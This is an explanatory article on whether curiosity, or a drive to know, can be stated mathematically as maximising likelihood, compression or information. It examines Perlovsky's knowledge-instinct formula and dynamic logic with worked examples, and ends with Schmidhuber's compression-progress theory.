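# Whether the drive to improve our models of the world can be stated mathematically, for example as maximising likelihood

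## The drive to know and the ways of measuring fit

The drive to know is a proposed motive, in people and perhaps in many animals, to improve their internal models of the world. An internal model is a representation, in a mind or a machine, used to predict what the senses will detect. Someone who lifts a milk carton expecting it to be full has a model of its weight, and corrects that model when their arm flies up. Psychologists have argued for such a motive since the 1950s. Later theorists tried to express it mathematically, as a single quantity that the mind maximises. Leonid Perlovsky, who calls the drive the knowledge instinct, defines this quantity as the similarity between mental models and incoming signals. Others have proposed likelihood, compression or information.

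The proposal combines three claims, any of which can be true without the others. The descriptive claim is that perception and learning can be described as maximising some measure of fit, meaning how well a model's expectations match the data it receives. The motivational claim is that creatures seek to raise this measure, as they seek food. The hedonic claim is that pleasure reflects how well they are doing so. Perlovsky, Bonniot-Cabanac and Cabanac (2010), in *Curiosity and Pleasure*, make all three. They observe that every mathematical model of learning contains a mechanism for increasing the match between sensory signals and mental representations, and from this they infer an innate and primary drive to increase it. Following a theory by Stephen Grossberg and Daniel Levine, they add that emotions signal whether the drive is satisfied or frustrated.

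The fact that a system's behaviour can be described as maximising or minimising some quantity is weak evidence that the system is motivated to do so. A marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl minimises its potential energy, but nobody thinks it wants to. In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) propose a single objective for perception and action, but concede that their measure can describe any system that has settled down, if the system's actual behaviour is chosen as the target. The descriptive claim is therefore easy to satisfy unless somebody fixes the measure in advance, and the claim about motivation needs separate evidence.

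Motive and pleasure can come apart as well. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, recounts an experiment by Hsee and Ruan in which people sat in a room with thirty trick pens. Ten had a red sticker and always gave a mildly painful shock when clicked, ten had a green sticker and never did, and ten had a yellow sticker and might do either. Left to themselves, the participants clicked more yellow pens than red and green ones together. They would risk pain to find out something trivial. (Finding out may still have been pleasant; the count of clicks cannot settle that.)

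### Why psychologists proposed a drive at all

The prevailing theories of motivation in the first half of the twentieth century traced behaviour to the reduction of bodily drives such as hunger and sex. Zuckerman explains in *Theoretical Background* that exploration did not fit these theories because its source seemed to lie in novel stimuli or tensions in the brain rather than in a recurring deficit of the tissues. The best-known evidence came from Harry Harlow, who gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle that opened only when they worked six catches, clasps and levers in the right order. The monkeys worked at it avidly even though they got no food for solving it, and their learning curve looked like that of hungry or thirsty animals working for a reward. Daniel Berlyne added that play and exploration appear too early in life for an animal to have learned to associate them with food or safety.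 He also distinguished perceptual curiosity, which novel stimuli arouse and continued exposure reduces, from epistemic curiosity, a desire for knowledge. Kidd and Hayden (2015) report in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* that he ascribed epistemic curiosity mainly to humans.

Leon Festinger linked the drive to know to discomfort. People who notice that their conduct contradicts their professed beliefs often show bodily signs of distress, such as a change in skin conductance, and they try to remove the contradiction. Levine and Perlovsky (2008), in *Simplifying Heuristics Versus Careful Thinking*, count this among the evidence for a knowledge instinct. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described curiosity as an unpleasant feeling of deprivation that arises when a person perceives a gap in their knowledge and is relieved by the answer. He thought at the time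 that whether curiosity is a drive was probably unanswerable, but in Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know* (2016) he said that the drive to learn deserves the same status as the drives to eat, drink and reproduce.

The encyclopedia article *Stimulation Drives* reviews much the same animal experiments but concludes that animals want stimulation and changes in it, and that learning is a by-product. Monkeys confined in the dark press a lever just for a flash of light, and press more often the longer they have been confined. It is hard to see what the flash teaches them. Given two films with identical content, they watch the brighter or better-focused one for longer. Levine and Perlovsky describe a drive to save mental effort that opposes the drive to know, and they see it in the rules of thumb people use to choose, say, a box of cereal. If they are right, even a creature with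 a knowledge instinct will often stop well short of the best model available to it.

The experiments are good evidence that animals and people will work for something other than food, sex and safety, but they don't establish what that something is. Mathematics helps here because optimising different candidate quantities leads to different behaviour.

### Likelihood, surprise and code length

Suppose a bent coin lands heads 80% of the time, and three models of it give heads probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Ten tosses produce eight heads. The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the observed data, which here is the product of the probabilities of the ten outcomes. The likelihood is about 0.0010 for the 0.5 model, 0.0052 for the 0.7 model and 0.0067 for the 0.8 model.

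Such products shrink towards zero as data accumulate, so it is easier to work with logarithms. The surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2. Under the 0.7 model, a head has a surprise of 0.51 bits and a tail 1.74. Heads come up four times in five, so the average is 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 1.74 = 0.76 bits per toss. The negative of this average is the model's average log-likelihood, which is better the closer it is to zero.

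| Probability the model gives to heads | Average log-likelihood (bits per toss) | Shortfall from the best model (bits per toss) | Code length for 1,000 tosses (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.28 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | −0.76 | 0.04 | 759 |
| 0.8 | −0.72 | 0 | 722 |

No model does better on average than −0.72. The remaining 0.72 bits are the coin's entropy, the unpredictability left over when one knows the coin perfectly. The shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra surprise from using a distribution $q$ when the true one is $p$:

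$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the model matches the coin and positive otherwise. For a given coin, raising the average log-likelihood is the same as lowering the divergence. But the average log-likelihood also depends on the coin. A perfect model of a fair coin scores −1.00, which is worse than the mediocre 0.7 model scores on the bent coin.

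The last column comes from coding. A code that records the tosses in few binary digits gives short codewords to common outcomes. Pairs of tosses, for example, can be written as 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads and 111 for two tails. Two heads come up 64% of the time, so the average is 1.56 digits per pair, or 0.78 per toss, compared with 1 for a plain record. Longer blocks bring the average down towards 0.72 per toss. In general, the number of digits an ideal code uses for an outcome equals the outcome's surprise under the model the code is built on, so the model that gives the data the highest likelihood also gives the shortest code.

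A "model" that lists the ten tosses in order gives them a likelihood of 1, the best possible, but is useless for predicting the eleventh. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) therefore scores a mental model by the length of the description it gives of future data, plus the length of the model itself. The model's length is multiplied by a weight λ, with values above 1 strongly favouring simple models and values below 1 allowing more complex ones. The list of tosses gains nothing under this score, because it shortens the description of the data only by making the model longer by the same amount.

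### Mutual information

The relevant kind of information here is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, a red one that lands heads 80% of the time and a blue one that lands heads 20% of the time. If someone draws a coin at random and tosses it without seeing its colour, heads and tails are equally likely, so their uncertainty about the toss is one bit. If they see the colour first, their uncertainty is only 0.72 bits. The mutual information between colour and toss is the difference, 0.28 bits.

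Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, connected this quantity with likelihood. They were after a practical way to maximise the information that passes through a noisy channel, such as a population of neurons encoding an image, and the exact quantity is usually too hard to compute. Their substitute is a lower limit:

$$I(x;y)\;\ge\;H(x)+\langle \log q(x\mid y)\rangle$$

Here $x$ is the data, $y$ is whatever carries information about it, $H(x)$ is the entropy of the data (its variety), and the angled brackets mark the average log-likelihood of a model $q$ that predicts $x$ from $y$. The bound follows because mutual information equals $H(x)$ minus the uncertainty about $x$ that remains once $y$ is known, and no model's average negative log-likelihood can be lower than that remaining uncertainty, since a KL divergence is never negative.

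In the bag example, $x$ is the toss and $y$ is the colour. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.7 for red and 0.3 for blue yields a lower limit of 1 − 0.76 = 0.24 bits. Correcting the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 raises the limit to 0.28, the true value. A model that ignores the colour gets zero. The gap between the limit and the true value is exactly an average KL divergence, as *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) explains. Here the gap is 0.04 bits for the first model and 0.28 for the one that ignores the colour, the same values as in the table.

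While the data are fixed, $H(x)$ is constant, so each bit added to the average log-likelihood adds a bit to the lower limit on information. The true information between colour and toss stays at 0.28, but a better model can use more of it. Where $y$ is the creature's own internal code for $x$, a better code can raise the information itself. For a passive observer, it hardly matters whether we call the drive one for likelihood, compression or information.

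### When the creature chooses its data

Animals turn their heads, open doors and walk away, so they partly determine what they will have to predict.

In the earlier example of the single coin, the model correctly gives heads a probability of 0.8. If the creature bends the coin further, until it always lands heads, the average log-likelihood rises from −0.72 to −0.32. Yet the model has become less accurate, since its KL divergence from the coin has risen from 0 to 0.32. If the creature then revises the model to expect heads every time, it reaches a perfect score of 0, but the model captures only the dull fact that the coin always lands heads.

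Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, work this out in general. They consider an agent with a target distribution $\tilde p$ over the observations $o$ that it would like to have, and compare two ways of pursuing it. The agent can act so as to maximise the average log-likelihood of its observations under the target, or it can act so that the actual distribution $p$ of its observations matches the target. One line relates the two:

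$$\langle\log \tilde p(o)\rangle=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)-H(o)$$

Maximising likelihood thus means matching the target while reducing the variety of what one observes. In a simulation where the target had two humps, the likelihood maximiser concentrated all its future observations in a narrow spike at the highest point, while the matcher reproduced both humps almost exactly.

The lost variety matters because part of it is information about the hidden causes of the observations. The entropy of the observations is the sum of this information and noise. In the bag example, the 1 bit of entropy consists of 0.72 bits of noise and 0.28 bits of information about which coin is in hand. An agent that reduces the entropy reduces both. Millidge and colleagues conclude that exploring to gain information, which several theorists reward directly, follows from matching a target distribution and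 not from maximising likelihood. Their target represents what the agent wants, not what it believes, but Hafner and colleagues use the agent's own model of the world as the target and find a similar split. One part of their objective favours accurate prediction of inputs, and the other favours diverse inputs. The diversity part can be ignored when a learner works from a fixed dataset, but in general it must be kept when the learner can influence what it sees.

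We can compare the measures by how they rank four things a creature might watch. In each case, the creature sees the coin's colour before the toss and has the best possible model.

| What the creature watches | Variety of the tosses (bits) | Average log-likelihood (bits) | Information from colour (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin that always lands heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A red and a blue coin, both fair | 1 | −1 | 0 |
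| Red lands heads 80% of the time, blue 20% | 1 | −0.72 | 0.28 |
| Red always lands heads, blue always tails | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each figure for information is the sum of the two figures before it. The coin that always lands heads ties for first place on likelihood, and takes first place alone if the creature sometimes misreads a colour. On information, it ties for last with the pair of fair coins, which are varied but unpredictable. Information is highest when the thing being watched is both varied and predictable.

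Roboticists have used predictive information, the mutual information between past and future sensory states, to generate behaviour. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) expresses this quantity as the diversity of the future minus its unpredictability. *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (2013) describes an earlier experiment with a chain of coupled robots, in which the predictive information of a single wheel counter was highest when the robots cooperated and the whole chain could move around.

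Living creatures do not behave as if they were maximising likelihood from one moment to the next. In one of the experiments that *Stimulation Drives* reviews, monkeys spent two, four or eight hours in an empty, lit box, where there was very little they could not predict. Afterwards they could push open a small door and look at a colony of other monkeys, and the longer they had been shut in, the more often they opened it. *Boredom and curiosity* finds the same drive in people, who turn from monotonous sources to almost anything more informative when they are bored, and seek the particular information they lack when they are curious. But a creature that maximised likelihood over its whole future might open the door too, because it cannot stay in the box for life and what it learns by looking out may spare it surprises later.

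## The knowledge instinct: maximising the similarity of models and signals

A monkey that pushes open the door of its box is looking for something new to see. Leonid Perlovsky, who developed his theory while working on sensors at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, thinks a drive to know operates much earlier, whenever an animal recognises anything.

### Why seeing should need a drive

Perlovsky (2007) begins his argument in *Neural Dynamic Logic of Consciousness* by pointing out that the angle, light and surroundings of an object usually differ from those of earlier encounters, so a stored image of a chair never exactly matches the chair in the room. On his simplified account of vision, the eye sends an image to the visual cortex, memory sends images of expected objects to the same area, and a person perceives the chair when the two match. They match only if the remembered image changes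 to fit the new one. An animal that could not make such changes could not find food or spot a predator. Since every other need therefore depends on this ability, Perlovsky infers an inborn drive to make the changes. *Drive for Creativity* (2011) argues in evolutionary terms that this drive had to evolve along with internal representations, because a creature that has them must modify them to fit its signals.

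Perlovsky gets from a need to a drive by using Grossberg and Levine's theory of emotions, published in 1987 as part of a model of Pavlovian conditioning. In their theory a drive works like an internal sensor, such as the one that measures blood sugar and reacts when it drops too low. Emotions are the neural signals that carry the sensor's reading to the parts of the brain that recognise things and make decisions. There they direct attention to whatever might meet the need, so a hungry animal notices food first. Perlovsky (2011), in *Language and Cognition Interaction Neural Mechanisms*, adds one more sensor to the dozens the body already has. It measures the similarity between what an animal's models lead it to expect and what its senses deliver, and its signals are the aesthetic emotions. He takes the word "aesthetic" from Kant and applies it to any feeling that concerns knowledge rather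 than a bodily need, whether or not art is involved.

Similarity differs from blood sugar in two ways that complicate the extension. The sensor detects when blood sugar rises above or falls below a safe range, but similarity has no such range because more of it is always better. Blood sugar is also a single concentration that a cell can detect, while similarity depends on every signal and every model at once, so it is hard to say what in the brain would measure it.

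The need for adjustment does not establish a motive either, since a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl without having one. Perlovsky (2010), in *Physics of the mind*, calls the matching process an instinct because it is inborn and does not depend on the will, but by that standard the narrowing of the pupil in bright light is also an instinct. He has better evidence in the play of children, cubs and piglets, who in his view are fitting their inborn models of movement to their own weight and surroundings long before they need those models in response to hunger or fear. Animals do seem to seek play, but it is a different activity from matching a remembered chair to a seen one, and the argument from perception does not cover it. Kozma and co-authors, who work with the same theory, more cautiously write that the matching mechanism is "postulated to exist" because the organism needs to satisfy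 the instinct.

### The formula

Perlovsky measures similarity with a single number:

$$L=\prod_{n=1}^{N}\;\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(h)\,l(X(n)\mid h)$$

$X(n)$ is the signal that arrives at the $n$th of $N$ sensory neurons. The index $h$ labels the $H$ models that might explain it, such as models of a chair, a table and a lamp. Each model has adjustable parameters $S_h$, such as the object's position, orientation and lighting, which determine its prediction $M_h(S_h,n)$ of the signal that neuron $n$ should receive if the object is there. The conditional similarity $l(X(n)\mid h)$ is large when the signal is close to the prediction. Perlovsky usually uses a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the prediction, and a wider curve means a vaguer model. The weight $r(h)$ is the share of the signals that model $h$ is expected to account for, and the shares add up to 1.

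For each signal, $L$ sums over the models because the mind does not know in advance which object the signal came from. The models are alternatives, and the probabilities of alternatives add. $L$ then multiplies these sums across signals because every signal is a separate piece of evidence that may matter. If all the models give one signal a similarity of zero, that signal's factor is zero and so is $L$, however well they explain the other signals.

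When the conditional similarities are probability densities, $L$ is the likelihood of the data. Perlovsky prefers the word similarity because the models may be badly wrong at first, and he holds that $L$ comes to approximate a true probability only as learning succeeds. Multiplying usually assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but the signals from neighbouring points on a chair are not. He answers that the model already contains this dependence, since it predicts all those points together, so only the leftover errors have to be independent.

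Learning changes only the parameters and the shares in the formula; the signals are given. As it stands, the formula describes an observer who does not choose which signals to receive, so it cannot explain why Harlow's monkeys worked at their puzzle or why other monkeys opened a door.

### Four signals and two models

To see how the learning works, suppose four signals arrive with the values 0, 1, 9 and 10, and two models are available to explain them. The models start out vague and nearly alike. One predicts 4 and the other 6, both have a spread (standard deviation) of 3, and each has a share of one half.

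The first step is to work out how strongly each signal belongs to each model. Perlovsky's association weight is the model's part of the sum for that signal:

$$f(h\mid n)=\frac{r(h)\,l(X(n)\mid h)}{\sum_{h'} r(h')\,l(X(n)\mid h')}$$

The signal 0 lies a little nearer to the lower model, which gets a weight of 0.75 against 0.25 for the upper one. For the signal 1 the weights are 0.71 and 0.29, for 9 they are 0.29 and 0.71, and for 10 they are 0.25 and 0.75. Each model then moves to the weighted average of the signals. The lower model moves to (0.75 × 0 + 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 9 + 0.25 × 10) / 2, or about 2.9, and the upper one moves to 7.1. With the spreads still at 3, the natural logarithm of $L$ rises from −12.4 to −11.7.

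Ding (2006), in *Phenomenology-Based Inverse Scattering for Sensor Information Fusion*, a report from the same laboratory, also gives rules for re-estimating the shares and the spreads. A model's new share is the average of its association weights, and the square of its new spread is the weighted average of the squared distances between the signals and its prediction. Repeating the whole cycle gives this:

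| Step | Lower model | Upper model | Spread | log L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | 6.00 | 3.00 | −12.36 |
| 1 | 2.90 | 7.10 | 4.01 | −11.67 |
| 2 | 2.61 | 7.39 | 3.85 | −11.63 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 7.81 | 3.55 | −11.50 |
| 4 | 1.57 | 8.43 | 2.95 | −10.98 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 9.24 | 1.59 | −8.55 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 0.50 | −5.68 |

After six steps there is one model for the low pair and one for the high pair, and the association weights are practically 1 or 0. Perlovsky calls this change from vague to crisp models dynamic logic, because statements like "this signal belongs to the lower model" become definitely true or false only at the end. The spread grows at the first step, though, because a spread of 3 was too small to fit the data while the models were in the middle of the range.

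Perlovsky defines an aesthetic emotion as a change in $L$. An increase is pleasant and a decrease is unpleasant. Since $L$ rises at every step of the algorithm, he writes that the system "enjoys learning". On the logarithmic scale, the pleasure in the example is moderate at first (0.69), nearly vanishes at step 2 (0.04), is greatest at step 6 (2.88), and stops when there is nothing left to learn. This agrees with his remark that adults hardly notice these emotions while they understand their surroundings adequately. It agrees less well with *Beauty and art. Cognitive function, evolution and Mathematical Models of the Mind* (2010), where he equates the feeling of harmony with the correspondence between models and world, because that correspondence can stay high without changing.

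Unpleasant emotions follow when no model can explain something we encounter. In the same work Perlovsky imagines doors that will not open, water that will not pour and teeth that cannot bite an apple, and expects them to cause terror. Similarly, log $L$ in the example falls from −5.7 to −46.4 if a fifth signal arrives with the value 5, which is far from both sharpened models.

But $L$ also falls when a fifth signal arrives at exactly 0.5, where the lower model predicts it. Log $L$ goes from −5.68 to −6.59, because each new signal multiplies $L$ by another factor and this one is less than 1. Taken literally, the definition makes a perfectly fulfilled expectation unpleasant. Dividing log $L$ by the number of signals fixes this, since the average rises from −1.42 to −1.32. Treating changes in $L$ as feelings across a stretch of experience, and not just while processing one fixed set of signals,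 requires this correction or something like it.

### A familiar algorithm

Statisticians know this procedure as the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin named and put in general form in 1977. Its expectation step computes how strongly each data point belongs to each model, and its maximisation step re-estimates the models with those weights. Ding's rules for the association weights, the shares and the spreads are exactly the EM rules for a mixture of Gaussian models. The only difference is that the other parameters move a small step uphill in each cycle instead of jumping straight to their best values. EM with such partial steps is a standard variant called generalised EM.

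Perlovsky's own papers describe the learning as a continuous movement of the parameters, at a rate given by the right-hand side of this equation:

$$\frac{\partial \ln L}{\partial S_h}=\sum_n f(h\mid n)\,\frac{\partial \ln l(X(n)\mid h)}{\partial S_h}$$

The left-hand side is the slope of log $L$. Differentiating the logarithm of each sum in the formula gives, for each model, the derivative of its term divided by the whole sum. This quotient equals the model's association weight times the derivative of its own log-similarity, so the two sides are equal. Dynamic logic in this form is therefore gradient ascent on the log-likelihood, a standard optimisation method.

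What remains distinctive is the insistence on starting vague. That too has a close relative, known as deterministic annealing, which researchers borrowed from statistical physics around 1990. Annealing softens the associations at the outset by raising every similarity to a power between 0 and 1, and then brings the power gradually up to 1. For a bell curve, raising it to the power ½ has the same effect, apart from a constant factor, as doubling the square of its spread, so the softened models are simply vaguer ones. Ding recommends something very similar when data are scarce:

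$$C_h=C_{1h}\,e^{-\beta t}+C_{0h}+\hat C_h$$

Here $C_h$ is the squared spread that the algorithm uses, $\hat C_h$ is the squared spread estimated from the data, $t$ is the step number, $C_{1h}$ is a large initial vagueness that fades at a rate set by $\beta$, and $C_{0h}$ is a minimum set by the known error of the sensor. The procedure with this rule is effectively EM with gradual sharpening. The table shows the case without the rule, where the spreads are estimated from the data alone.

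The distinction affects the claim about enjoyment. Perlovsky and Ding both cite a proof that $L$ increases at each step, but the proof applies to the version in which the data alone determine the spreads. If a schedule keeps a spread wider than the data alone would make it, $L$ may fall. The guarantee of constant pleasure therefore does not extend to the version in which vagueness decreases most reliably.

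They also state, as a theorem, that the process converges to the maximum of $L$, but a procedure that increases $L$ at every step can settle below the maximum. If both models in the example start at exactly 5, each takes half of every signal, both stay at 5, and log $L$ settles at −11.72. A slight nudge would free them here, but larger problems have true local maxima, lower than the overall maximum, where an algorithm can get stuck. Perlovsky's claim elsewhere that the vague start helps to avoid these local maxima is easier to defend.

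In his 2011 paper Perlovsky goes further and calls dynamic logic and the knowledge instinct mathematically equivalent, arguing that dynamic logic increases $L$ at each step. This confuses maximising a quantity with one method of doing so. A blind search that made random changes and kept only the improvements would also increase $L$ whenever it kept a change. The two claims need separate evidence, because brains could maximise something like $L$ by another method, or use a vague-to-crisp process for another purpose.

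### The problem of combinations

Perlovsky's main argument for dynamic logic is that it overcomes a difficulty that had defeated artificial intelligence since the 1950s. Multiplying out the formula for $L$ gives one term for every way of assigning signals to models, or $H^N$ terms. For two models and four signals that is 16. For 100 models and 100 signals it is $100^{100}$, which he compares with the number of elementary-particle events in the history of the universe. In his account, every earlier approach had a similar problem with the number of combinations. Programs that learned from examples needed examples of objects in all their combinations, programs that followed rules needed more and more sub-rules for special cases, and programs that fitted models to data had to try all the ways of dividing up the data.

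Perlovsky illustrates the gain with a tracking problem. Six scans by a sensor yield 3,000 points, of which 18 come from three moving objects and the rest are clutter. The objects' signals are only half as strong as the clutter. The algorithm starts with one very vague track, adds a second and a third along the way, and finds all three objects after 20 cycles. He estimates that this takes about a million operations, against roughly $10^{1500}$ for a method that compares every possible assignment of points to objects. In another demonstration, the algorithm finds three curved shapes, "smiles" and "frowns", in an image where the noise is stronger than the shapes. Ding reports that this takes $10^8$ operations, against at least $10^{30}$ for brute force.

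The results are impressive as engineering, but the comparison gives dynamic logic in particular too much credit. Nobody has to multiply the formula out. In the four-signal example, computing $L$ takes eight values of a bell curve, two for each signal, not sixteen products. The explosion is a problem for methods that assign each signal wholly to one model and then compare all the possible assignments. Any method that lets a signal belong partly to several models avoids it, and EM had been doing so for years. However, such methods are not guaranteed to find the best solution. Even the simpler task of splitting points into groups with the least total squared distance from the group averages is NP-hard, which means no known method is both fast and always right.

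Perlovsky traces the explosion to Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931, which in his words showed formal logic to be "inexorably inconsistent and self-contradictory". Gödel actually proved that a consistent system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements undecided and cannot prove its own consistency. Assigning 3,000 points to a handful of objects is a finite problem, which a computer could solve given enough time. It would take a long time, but Gödel's theorem is not the reason. The mathematics of $L$ does not depend on this part of the theory.

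### A likelihood without a maximum

The formula has a more serious fault, which affects all mixtures of this kind. Suppose the lower model in the example moves to exactly 0 and narrows, while the upper one spreads out to cover 1, 9 and 10. A bell curve always encloses an area of 1, so its peak rises as it narrows, and the factor for the signal 0 grows without limit. The other three factors hardly change, because the broad model still gives those signals a modest density. When the narrow model's spread reaches 0.001, log $L$ is −5.2, already higher than the sensible solution's −5.7, and each further tenfold reduction in the spread adds 2.3.

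So when the spreads are free, the similarity has no maximum for the knowledge instinct to reach. Fitting one signal ever more closely, and the rest badly, can always raise it further. The sensible solution is a local maximum, which the algorithm found because it started from vague models in the middle and climbed. From the wrong starting point, it would have kept increasing the similarity without limit.

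The usual remedies are easy to apply. One is to forbid spreads below some minimum, as Ding's term $C_{0h}$ does. Another is to give all the models the same spread, so that none can shrink onto one signal without leaving others unexplained. A third is to multiply $L$ by a prior probability that makes tiny spreads very unlikely. Each brings in something from outside the data: the precision of the senses, a belief that objects are equally variable, or an expectation about how variable they are. A minimum seems the most natural choice for an animal, because sense organs have limited precision. The drive then maximises similarity down to that limit, which evolution or experience has to set.

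A minimum spread does not stop the number of models from growing, because extra models either improve the fit or leave it unchanged. Perlovsky therefore multiplies $L$ by what he calls a skeptic penalty function. His example is $\exp(-N_{\mathrm{par}}/2)$, where $N_{\mathrm{par}}$ is the total number of adjustable parameters in all the models. He identifies it with the Akaike information criterion, a standard rule for comparing models of different sizes, but it is only half as strict, because it takes half a unit off the log-likelihood for each parameter instead of a full unit. He also says the penalty should be steeper when there are fewer data, but his example does not depend on the amount of data.

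The difference can decide how many concepts a mind should have. In the four-signal example, with the minimum spread set at 0.1, the scores are these:

| Number of models | log L | Parameters | Score with Perlovsky's penalty | Score with Akaike's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11.72 | 2 | −12.72 | −13.72 |
| 2 | −5.68 | 5 | −8.18 | −10.68 |
| 3 | −2.84 | 8 | −6.84 | −10.84 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 11 | −5.51 | −11.01 |

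Two models score best under Akaike's penalty, one for each pair of signals, while four score best under Perlovsky's, one for each signal, which amounts to a list of the data. Four signals are far too few to trust either rule, and the two would disagree less often with plenty of data. Still, a drive to maximise $L$ does not by itself determine how finely to divide up the world, because someone has to choose how much better the fit must be to justify a more complex model.

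### The information version

For images, Ding uses a variant that raises each pixel's factor to the power of the pixel's brightness. Each pixel's contribution to log $L$ is then weighted by its brightness, as if a bright pixel were many signals arriving at the same spot. Ding writes that this measure can in certain cases be interpreted as the mutual information in the models about the image, and prefers such measures when the models are rough approximations rather than accurate statistical descriptions.

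In 1988 Ralph Linsker proposed infomax, the principle that a layer of neurons should set its connections so that its output carries as much information as possible about its input. In the four-signal example, the output can be a label for the model to which a signal belongs. At the start, the associations are so vague that the label carries only 0.16 bits about which of the four signals arrived. Once the models have sharpened, it carries 1 bit. Likelihood and information rise together during this process, but the two objectives differ when enough labels are available. Infomax would then give each signal its own label, which carries 2 bits, while maximising likelihood with a strict enough penalty would stop at two models. A layer of neurons that copied its input would do very well by Linsker's standard, if noise and the number of neurons allowed it, without learning anything about where the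 input came from.

### From chairs to the meaning of life

Perlovsky applies the same formula at many levels. A model's activation is the sum of its association weights over all the signals, which is 2 for each model in the example. These activations serve as the signals for the level above. A model of a chair responds to patterns of light, and a model of a concert hall responds to rows of chairs, a stage and an audience. Each level also has a reserve of dormant models, so vague that they match everything slightly. A signal that no active model explains is assigned to a dormant one by default. New concepts arise when enough of these signals accumulate to push a dormant model past a threshold, so that it becomes active and begins to grow more precise.

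Perlovsky describes a simulation of this second level. The data were 16,000 situations, each a collection of objects drawn from 1,000 kinds. In half of the situations certain objects always occurred together, and in the other half the objects were random. Perlovsky estimates that finding the recurring groups by sorting the situations would have taken about $10^{40{,}000}$ operations. The algorithm found them within a few cycles.

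He doubts that a person could get much higher through experience alone, because most combinations of objects and events mean nothing and a lifetime is too short to test them. Language provides the missing guidance. In what he calls the dual model, each concept has a part that models the world and a part that models words, joined by an inborn connection. Children learn the words ready-made, so by the age of five or seven they can talk about good and bad people, but their models of actual people may stay vague for life. If that is right, people who talk fluently about something can feel they understand it even when their model of it is vague.

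The models at the top of the hierarchy are meant to unify the whole of a person's experience. In *Physics of the Mind*, Perlovsky (2016) interprets them as models of the meaning and purpose of life, and interprets the emotions that accompany their improvement as emotions of the beautiful. These models are the vaguest because each level inherits the vagueness of the levels below it.

A difficulty grows at higher levels of the hierarchy, because above the lowest level a model's "signals" are the outputs of other models. In Perlovsky's account, higher and lower models adapt to each other, so two levels can increase their similarity by coming to match each other, even if neither matches the world any better. Fingelkurts, Fingelkurts and Neves (2018), in *Mind the Physics*, independently support the idea of a hierarchy. In their recordings of the brain's electrical activity, short-lived groups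 of neurons combine into larger, nested groups, and the changes coincide with changes in what people experience. They accept Perlovsky's principles but want to add more basic ones, such as self-organisation. However, a brain's activity could be organised in this way without maximising similarity at any level.

### Evidence from the brain

Besides experiments on curiosity and aesthetic chills, Perlovsky's main empirical support is a 2006 brain-imaging study by Moshe Bar and colleagues. Participants saw pictures of objects so briefly that they recognised them only after repetition. The researchers compared brain activity when participants recognised an object with activity when they did not, using functional magnetic resonance imaging to locate the activity and magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields around the head, to time it. Perlovsky reports that the orbitofrontal cortex,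 part of the frontal lobe, became active 130 milliseconds after the visual cortex and 50 milliseconds before the area that recognises objects. He interprets this early activity as the source of a vague expectation that the brain sends down to compare with the image from the eye.

He also points out that if you look at an object, then close your eyes and imagine it, the imagined object is hazier than the seen one. He takes this as proof that the stored model is vague. But a detailed memory might also produce a hazy image if the signal from memory to the visual cortex is weak. People often recognise details in a photograph that they could not have recalled, so what they can picture is a poor guide to what they have stored.

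The imaging result supports one part of the theory. If a frontal region responds before the recognition area does, then recognition is not a one-way process from the eye upwards, and expectations have time to influence it. But Bar's account of the vagueness differs from Perlovsky's. The early frontal activity in Bar's study depended on the coarse, blurred content of the picture, and Bar's explanation is that a rough version of the image travels ahead quickly and prompts a guess about what the object might be. On that account the blur starts in the signal, whereas in Perlovsky's theory it is a property of the stored model before any signal arrives.

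By 2016 Perlovsky was writing that the study had "proved that the initial state of models is vague". A difference in timing between two regions cannot prove that. It does not measure a model's spread or show that the spread shrinks in step with improving fit, as the equations require. Many theories in which expectations guide perception would also predict the same order of events. The study also provides no evidence about the drive to improve models. The participants looked at pictures because the experimenters asked them to, and the recordings do not show whether recognising an object satisfied a need.

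## Rewarding progress instead of fit

Perlovsky's formula applies to signals that have already arrived. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, asks which signals a learner should look for. He measures fit by how far the learner can compress what it has observed, but he rewards improvement in that compression. The learner therefore gets no reward from data it can already compress well or data it will never be able to compress.

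### Beauty and interest

Schmidhuber equates the beauty of some data, for a given observer at a given time, with how compactly that observer can encode them. Someone who has seen many faces can store a prototype and encode each new face by its deviations from it. A face close to the prototype takes few bits, and he expects the person to find it beautiful. Interest is the rate at which beauty grows:

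$$I(D,O(t))\;\propto\;\frac{\partial B(D,O(t))}{\partial t}$$

Here $D$ is the data, $O(t)$ is the state of the observer at time $t$, and $B$ is beauty. A familiar tune can stay beautiful, but it stops being interesting once the listener has nothing left to learn from it.

His definition of beauty contains a slip. He writes that it is "proportional to the number of bits required" to encode the data, which would make a screen of random dots more beautiful than any face, but the example of the face only works if the opposite is true. The equation is correct if $B$ is minus the number of bits. A year earlier, in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) correctly defined the most beautiful of several comparable patterns as the one with the shortest description. The patterns must be comparable because total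 darkness has a shorter description than any face.

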